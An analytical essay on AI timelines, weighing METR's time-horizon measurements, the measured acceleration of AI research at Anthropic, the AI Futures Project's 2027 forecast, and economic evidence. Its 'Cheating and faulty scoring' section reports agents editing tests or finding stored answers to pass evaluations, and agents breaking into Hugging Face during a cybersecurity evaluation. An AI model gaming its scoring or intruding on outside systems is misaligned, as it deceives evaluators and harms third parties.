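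Part of this gap comes from measuring task length differently. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and it has estimated that an expert in the area could be up to ten times faster. A ten-hour task in METR's suite might therefore count as a one-hour task at OpenAI. Nobody has shown that the full factor of ten applies, but if it does, the remaining gap is only about three- or fourfold.

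The growth rate matters more to Naam's argument than the starting point, because exponential growth soon makes up for a low start. He notes that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. An 80% horizon of 2,000 hours is almost 13 doublings from his figure of 16 minutes in October 2026. It would be reached in early 2031 if the horizon doubles every four months, and in spring 2034 if it doubles every seven. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If growth stays that slow, even these dates are too early.

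OpenAI's own figures look better for AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could manage at this modest success rate more than doubled in seven months.

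Both findings can be true. Fitting METR's type of curve very roughly to these four percentages gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are weak evidence because they extend the curves far below the two-hour tasks, but the pattern resembles what METR measured for Opus 4.5.

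Agents' results on real work inside OpenAI support rapid growth in capabilities if occasional success is enough, but much slower growth if the work has to be dependable. Agents also did better at some types of task than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Researchers may hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement.

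METR has also tried a measure that relies less on clearly defined tasks with a pass mark. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human get the same improvement for their money. The first test was a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people had needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000, had expenditure horizons ranging from $0 to $3,300. The older models GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The test was hard because people had already highly optimised the training. Still, few people would have expected such small gains from a result of "at least 16 hours" on METR's main suite.

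### Cheating and faulty scoring

A program usually marks the answers, so an AI agent can sometimes pass without doing the task, for example by editing the tests or finding the stored answers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked.

Evaluators can count every detected case of cheating as a failure, which lowers the measured horizon, but they can't correct for cases they miss. Scoring errors can also understate what agents can do, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. Metavert mentions tasks in which agents aimed for the stated score threshold, as instructed, and lost marks for it.

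A constant amount of cheating would make little difference to the forecast. If cheating made every measured horizon twice as long as the true one, models would reach a horizon of one work-year one doubling later, and the growth rate would stay the same. To account for the trend, cheating would have to inflate each new model's horizon by a larger factor than the last one's. This is possible because more capable models are probably better at finding loopholes, but the inflation would have to reach 240-fold to explain the whole rise since GPT-4.

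### Whether the curve will flatten

Many things that grow exponentially at first later level off, following an S-shaped curve. An epidemic, for instance, slows as it runs out of people to infect. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, repeats a calculation that Anthropic's revenue would equal the output of the entire world in early 2028 if it kept growing at its recent rate, which it obviously won't.

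A simple S-curve for the time horizon is

horizon = K / (1 + (K/h₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

where h₀ is the horizon today, d is the initial doubling time, t is the time from now and K is a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 2,000 hours and the horizon today is 16. After four doubling times, the S-curve has reached 229 hours and a pure exponential 256. METR's measurement errors are far larger than that difference. After seven doubling times the S-curve is at 1,016 hours and the exponential at 2,048, so the flattening becomes plain only close to the ceiling.

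A sceptic is therefore right that the past trend cannot rule out a ceiling, but the trend also cannot show that one exists or where it lies. "All exponentials end" is as consistent with a ceiling of two centuries as with one of two days, so a sceptic who raises it also has to give a reason for growth to slow at a particular point.

Limits on computing power are one reason the trend might slow. Reinforcement learning is another, because companies increased their spending on it very quickly from a low base. Once it takes up a large share of the training budget, that spending can grow only as fast as the budget does. Much of the acceleration since 2024 has been in the subjects where this kind of training works best, so a return to something like the older seven-month doubling time is quite plausible. At that rate, AI systems would be able to complete tasks that take a person a year of work around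 2030.

People have announced a plateau too early before. In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that just making models larger was bringing smaller gains, and according to TIME, many articles said AI had hit a wall. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, which had record scores on several difficult tests. Sutskever may well have been right about larger models, since Bengio and colleagues write that the improvements of 2025 came mostly from better methods rather than larger training runs. A series of S-curves can approximate an exponential if a new method takes off as the old one levels out, but nobody can guarantee that another method will be ready in time.

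### Whether language models lack something essential

Some researchers expect a ceiling because of how language models work. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, still called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026. He has long argued that a system that produces an answer piece by piece risks going wrong at every step. If each step has a chance e of a fatal error, the chance of getting through n steps is

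(1 − e)^n

which shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer, however small e is.

If each minute of human work counts as a step, the 4-minute horizon METR measured for GPT-4 corresponds to an error rate of about 16% a minute, and a 16-hour horizon corresponds to 0.07%. The formula is correct if the error rate is fixed and mistakes can't be undone. But on METR's tasks the error rate has fallen more than 200-fold in three years, and agents now often notice and repair their own mistakes. These results don't address LeCun's wider claim that learning mainly from text doesn't give a system an adequate understanding of the physical world, because METR's tasks are almost all software.

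Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because AI agents could not keep learning on the job. By December, according to Twyman, he was describing new coding agents as a "powerful alien tool" that was transforming programming. His change of mind about programming doesn't necessarily bring his date for AGI closer, because an agent could do a great deal of coding in one session and still forget everything by the next.

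Evidence on these objections has to come from work that needs judgement or experience, which is the hardest to measure. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards such tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. If language models lacked something essential for this work, one would expect their results to stay poor while their coding horizons grew. Their improvement from "clearly below" to "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations is evidence against that, but it covers only one kind of task, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on similar tasks to remain hard to establish.

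## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Forecasters who extend a capability trend assume that research will continue at about its current pace. Those with the shortest timelines instead expect recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which each better AI system speeds up work on the next. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that the loop has started, and it persuaded the AI Futures Project to forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

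If progress became twice as fast and stayed at that pace, every remaining wait would halve, so a forecaster who expected AGI in 2050 would now expect it in 2038. The speed-up would have to keep growing to bring that forecast forward to 2027.

Progress will accelerate only if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. Suppose that each time algorithms double in efficiency, a company can do *a* times as much useful research per month, but the next doubling takes *b* times as much work because researchers have already used the easier ideas. Each doubling then takes *b/a* times as long as the one before. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 1.25, a first doubling of six months is followed by one of five months, then one of about four, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Something would obviously stop the doublings before then. If *b* is 1.75 instead, the doublings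 take six, seven and about eight months, so progress slows down even though AI does more and more of the work.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a model of whether these feedback effects could sustain themselves. Ramez Naam argued in September that they are too weak to do so. Nobody has measured a and b well enough to know whether they could, so most of the evidence concerns whether AI has sped up research so far.

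### Productive staff and faster progress

If AI made every researcher twice as productive, the pace of AI progress would less than double, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and part of the progress comes from training models with more computation, which would happen anyway. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more productive staff would have to be for overall progress to double. She now works at METR but had no part in its study.

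Suppose that computation and better algorithms normally contribute equally to progress. If computation keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 times is reasonable, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. She then assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

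speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing for experiments)

Without extra computing, doubling this speed requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra roughly estimates that a tenfold increase in labour is needed today. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days to work for each calendar day, which is worth far more than hiring nine colleagues for each.

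The same formulas imply that ordinary productivity gains speed up overall progress only a little. If staff become twice as productive, algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast and overall progress is only 1.2 times as fast. If they become 12 times as productive, overall progress is about 2.2 times as fast. These figures assume that labour has a weight of 0.5. If the weight were 0.3, the twelvefold gain would make overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

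### What METR measured

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

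METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growth in computation. The measurement it could publish uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

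METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that some members of the METR team disagreed.

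Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. Zvi Mowshowitz cites "at least 1.5x" from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 from the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the study, which finished training between July and October.

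These three models help test an objection by Toby Ord, which Rodriguez considers the strongest in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Such a jump should raise scores once, after which they should rise at the old rate. According to Mowshowitz, the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos, but the unreleased ones rule that out. Three models from a few months are limited evidence of a new rate, so Ord's reading is still possible.

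METR also repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and models. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, though most were near 2. Including models from all developers made more difference, lowering the acceleration to 1.4. Anthropic's figure may be higher because the company was catching up from a low start, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

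The public record fits the lower number better. On Epoch AI's index, the best score from any company kept rising at close to its earlier pace up to September 2026. A company that is catching up can double its own rate of progress without making the best score rise any faster. However, Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to undermine it, and ended up convinced by it.

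METR lists other ways its estimate could be wrong. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and it is uncertain how far work that is harder to grade has sped up. On the other hand, some growth rates seemed to be rising further, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where test scores have not accelerated much even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

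### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, which would have been the simplest alternative explanation. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez adds that such causes don't explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, since Claude became able to program on its own for hours at about the time the scores began to climb faster.

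Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so the public case relies heavily on what employees said. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, and it looks close to Cotra's tenfold estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person does not carry over to the whole company.

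METR has good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers were 19% slower when they used AI but believed it had made them faster. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, reports that METR could not complete a follow-up, partly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and so would not join the comparison group. The 2025 result is too old to show whether today's systems save time, but programmers could easily still be overestimating how much AI helps them.

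Self-reports can mislead in the other direction too. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report that used a staff survey to help argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR criticised the survey for its small sample and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed, on other evidence, that the risk was very low, but warned that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before AI could do all the research.

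Anthropic also classifies its research tasks by how much of the work Claude does. Claude led almost none of the work in early 2026 but about a quarter by August, though people still supervised it. If Claude did this quarter instantly and nothing else changed, staff would get through their work only 1.33 times as fast, since 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33. A twelvefold gain would therefore have to come mostly from help with the other three quarters, or from work nobody would have attempted before. One researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

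This agrees with what METR heard about how the acceleration happens. AI mainly assists researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" in this kind of work. The study is therefore evidence that AI can speed up AI research a great deal while people remain in charge of it. A forecaster who expected no acceleration until full automation should reconsider.

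### Evidence the public cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Even people who saw the data were unsure how to interpret it, because much of it had several plausible readings.

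Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has replied to Ord that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That is true, but outsiders can't use the hidden evidence to judge between 1.4 and 2, so they can only ask whether METR is competent and independent. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Halfway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

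Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

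Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI and not extra computation. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and in September it still reported no sustained doubling. These reports don't fit well with the suspicion that it would want to look fast because it was about to sell shares.

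The private version of the August report was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), that version's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

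Anthropic's share-offering documents then changed within weeks. One version said the company might "imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, a later version says the company has met it, based partly on what Anthropic expects from its next models. This reverses the company's earlier denial, but it does not independently confirm METR's figure, because both rely on Anthropic's data.

### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

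The AI Futures Project published its new forecast on 10 November, five days after METR's study. Lifland and colleagues first separated AI's contribution from other causes of faster progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times as fast. That speedup is five months ahead of the group's scenario *AI 2027*.

It also surprised their own model. Less than three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

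| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of higher productivity exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gain from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
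| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software research alone can sustain the loop | some time in 2027 |
| The group's own model, filtered to match METR's finding | February 2027 |

The group's "research taste" method estimates how well AI chooses and interprets experiments. It gives July with single best guesses and September when the group allows for uncertainty. This method and those based on staff reports and automation levels leave out any further acceleration from automation, so the group considers them conservative in that respect. The group also warns that the staff reports may be too optimistic.

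The filtered model starts from the group's full model, which simulates many futures, each with a different combination of values for uncertain quantities such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. The group kept only the futures that matched a 1.7-fold contribution from AI in November 2026. In half of those, a superhuman AI researcher existed by February 2027.

This is a legitimate way to update on evidence, but it is only as reliable as the model. If the true explanation for the acceleration isn't among the simulated futures, the filter selects unusual runs that happen to produce the right number. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why their model had been wrong. When they also required AI's contribution to have been 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later because the remaining futures had slower growth than usual.

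In the typical future that survives the filter, AI already had the research judgement of a median researcher by September 2026. This is doubtful because METR found, as Bot Mutiny notes, that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people's help. An AI system might have good research judgement and still lack other skills it needs to work alone, but METR's finding is still a reason to trust February 2027 less than the later dates in the table.

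Nearly all of the six methods use METR's estimate or data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. If Ord's 1.4 is right and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is only about 1.3. Before the study, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026, so the result on Ord's reading would not have surprised him much.

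The group's forecasts have moved later and then earlier since April 2025, when *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year for superhuman AI. Kokotajlo later gave 2028 as the most likely year for AI that matches top experts, with a median of 2030. In August 2026 he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, an easier milestone, would exist before 2029, and he still had the shortest timelines in the group. By November every member thought that milestone would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These are large changes for a year and a half, and the latest came mainly from one study of one company.

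### Whether the speed-up will keep growing

METR's study counters Anthropic's earlier claim that progress had not doubled, though less convincingly if Ord's reading of the scores is right. It only partly counters Naam's argument. If AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, it can contribute more than some economic models suggest. For example, if labour and computing contribute equally to algorithmic research and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double the speed of algorithmic progress and make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. In that model, AI could make progress 1.7 times as fast only if it also helped researchers get more from each experiment.

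But Naam doubts that the loop can sustain itself, and it could still fade even if AI has a large effect on research today. In Cotra's own calculation, faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so staff need ever more help from AI just to keep progress at its new pace. When she argues for a much faster acceleration, she assumes that AI's help will grow faster than this need. The doubling in staff reports between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model suggests that it might, but it comes from the same polls that METR considers very weak evidence.

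METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study. The lack of an obstacle doesn't show whether progress will accelerate further or continue at twice the old pace, but future measurements could. If Anthropic's scores rise three or four times as fast as before October 2025 while its computation grows at the usual rate, the feedback loop is getting stronger. If they keep rising at about twice the old rate, forecasters who moved their predictions to 2027 will have mistaken one large improvement for the start of runaway acceleration.

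The forecast of 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI systems might soon be able to build their own successors, though they could not yet. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which covers his essay, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify either measure, since Anthropic is the only source for the original schedule. Even if Anthropic follows both, delays of a few weeks would not move a forecast for late 2027 very far.

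## What the economy and financial markets show so far

Faster research at one AI company has not visibly changed life outside it. Most people do the same kinds of work as in 2022, and national output grows at about its usual rate. This is the simplest reason to doubt that transformative AI is close, because anyone can check it without trusting an AI company. How strongly it counts against an early arrival depends on what the economy would look like shortly beforehand.

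### Many firms use AI, but few report much effect

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks firms with employees whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% by 1 November, according to the Census results reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20–23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. That expectation was about right. If the share keeps rising by about eight percentage points a year, as it did over the past year, half of these firms will be using AI in late 2029.

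The wording of the question strongly affects the answers. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" and since November 2025 has asked about its use in any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes to the old question in September 2025, while about 30% said yes to the new one by February and 40.7% by October. A chart based on the old question had appeared to show large firms giving up on AI. The Bureau has since replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order, apparently without much effect on the answers so far.

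*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if it doubled their speed during that time, it would save them less than 4% of a 40-hour week. They expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year.

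McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit from AI had stayed at 37%. Goldman Sachs surveyed small businesses that had been through its training programme and found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully built it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

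National statistics are consistent with what the executives reported. In August 2026 The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, put growth in American output per hour only slightly above its 2004–2019 trend. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) describes the boom that began in the mid-1990s, when productivity grew by 3.6% a year instead of 1.7% for about eight years. Nothing on that scale is visible yet, and even that boom was far too small to count as transformative.

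These figures are good evidence against transformative AI arriving by 2029 through ordinary firms gradually getting more out of tools like the present ones. They are much weaker evidence about AI that nobody has built yet, because executives looking back over three years are mostly judging systems that could not work alone for more than a few minutes.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of a possible effect on employment concerns young people in jobs AI can partly do, such as programming and customer service. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, and found that employment of 22–25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers was stable.

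Exame's *Mercado de trabalho sente efeito da IA primeiro entre jovens* (2026), a Brazilian news report on the August revision, reports a gap of 19% in June 2026, up from 15% on the same measure in July 2025. The gap exists mainly because firms are hiring fewer young people. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say the data do not prove that AI is the cause, and they found no widespread displacement of workers.

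Other studies give reasons to doubt a large effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that graduates' unemployment did not spike in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. This is compatible with the gap in exposed occupations, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop adds to that gap without being unemployed. The Canadian data are harder to reconcile with a large effect. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (HeadTopics, 2026) reports that between 2022 and 2026 the hiring rate for 15–29-year-olds fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs AI could most easily take over.

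Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026) reports that employers cited AI in 116,175 job cuts announced between January and August 2026, about 22% of the total. Those cuts equal less than 0.1% of the American labour force, and companies often cut costs or restructure at the same time. Advertised pay has risen faster in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs, especially for senior staff.

A modest drop in junior hiring should hardly change anyone's timeline, because it could be the first sign of AI that will soon do whole jobs or, just as easily, the effect of useful software that never will. A large fall in employment across all ages would be more informative, but there has been none.

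### Much more code, slightly more software

Software is the field in which AI is most advanced, so it shows best what happens after AI speeds up part of a job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. Developers who had adopted all three increased their output by these factors:

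| Measure | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when it is ready. This is the weak-link problem from growth theory, within a single industry. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows at 0.25, so more of one is a very poor replacement for the other.

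A simple example with two equally important stages shows how strict that limit is. If code is produced *a* times as fast as before and the human work after it goes *b* times as fast, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × 1/a³ + ½ × 1/b³)^(−1/3)

Output rises by 24% when *a* is 2.8 and *b* is 1, and by only 26% with unlimited code. In this example, faster coding has already brought nearly all the benefit it can. But if AI also made the later stage 2.8 times as fast, output would be 2.8 times as high.

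The number of new apps has grown sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but Demirer and colleagues found no rise in the total use of new apps during their first three months in any of the four marketplaces they examined. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, so it could miss some of the benefit.

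### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general explanation for this gap between ability and effect. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider both normal and transformative. They agree that AI could eventually change the world, and their disagreement with forecasters who give early dates is largely about speed.

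When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. They saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often meant a new building and newly trained staff. Productivity therefore rose decades after the motors became available.

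Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's progress in the same way. Narayanan's slides give examples for software: language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product, people making simple apps with it are early adopters, and software tailored to each person would be the adaptation. Each stage moves at its own speed. A company can train a better model in months, but hospitals won't rewrite their procedures any sooner as a result, and courts will still have to decide who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect use in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

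They have since defended the view in a May 2025 post, *AGI is not a milestone*, which argues that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. In July they asked whether AI could slow science by increasing the output of research without increasing progress. In September they published a guide to the original essay, which they are expanding into a book.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well explain some of its popularity, but it does not show that the essay is wrong. A better reply is that electricity could never do a job by itself. An AI system that could do everything a remote employee does, including asking colleagues for missing information and checking its own work, would fit into arrangements that companies already have for people, so adopting it would take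 about as much reorganisation as hiring a contractor. New companies could also start with AI staff and undercut rivals that were slow to change.

This reply holds only for AI that does the whole job. The most independent agents in the GitHub study could submit a complete set of changes, but a person still had to review it. Even a perfect AI employee would have to wait for clinical trials, building permits and new power stations. So Narayanan and Kapoor's account should hold well for AI that does parts of jobs, but people with short timelines expect AI to start doing whole jobs. Slow adoption today cannot settle who is right. A later version of the GitHub study might, because releases should begin to catch up with commits if AI starts to handle whole jobs in software.

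Their account also has little bearing on the superhuman AI researcher, which needs no customer to reorganise.

### Revenue and investment

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than anything in the national accounts. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, rose 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He likes revenue as a measure because it is harder to game than a test score. In August 2026 Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion.

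Together that is roughly a tenth of one per cent of world output, but such a small share is compatible with AI becoming a large part of the economy within a few years. Revenue that grows 4.7-fold a year increases about 100-fold in three years, so if AI revenue were on course to reach 10% of world output by late 2029, it would be about where it is now. The same figure also fits a much slower future. If revenue only doubled each year, reaching 10% would take almost seven years, and Todd doubts that Anthropic can keep up its recent pace, partly because there is not enough computing power to serve so many customers.

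Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). That is more than 2% of American GDP, enough to matter to the whole economy. These companies have good information about demand, and their spending shows that they expect it to grow a great deal. But they would also build data centres for AI that was very profitable without being transformative, and their expectations could be wrong.

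The price of renting AI chips might distinguish these cases better. It used to fall by about 30% a year as chips improved, but Todd reports that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. If AI could fully replace an office worker, companies would bid up the rental price of the chips it runs on, perhaps towards the worker's wage of about $50 an hour. A leading chip rented for about $2 an hour, far below that level.

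### The argument from interest rates

Government bonds might reveal what investors expect long before output changes. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be far richer in ten years, or if they expect everyone to be dead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who held either belief would lend less, which would raise the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). Share prices are a worse guide, because rapid growth could raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

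In the simplest version of the theory, with no uncertainty, the real rate is

r = ρ + g/σ

where g is the growth of consumption per person and ρ measures how much people prefer having things sooner, including because they might die. The last term, σ, measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, close to actual rates in rich countries. Growth of 30% gives 31%. With σ at 2, the top of the usual range, 30% growth still gives 16%.

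Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post. They pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong.

Low rates do not rule out a modest chance of early arrival, however. Take a bond that pays $100 in ten years, adjusted for inflation. If growth stays ordinary, the equation makes it worth $82 today. If growth jumps to 30% after three years, it is worth only $14, because by then people are so rich that another $100 hardly matters. Investors who are unsure will pay an average of the two prices, weighted by probability:

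| Chance of 30% growth starting in three years | Price today | Real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $82 | 2.0% |
| 10% | $75 | 2.9% |
| 50% | $48 | 7.6% |
| 100% | $14 | 21.5% |

Rates near 2% therefore show that investors as a group do not see a 50% chance of explosive growth within three years. A 10% chance would raise rates by less than one percentage point, and many other factors could cause or mask a change that small.

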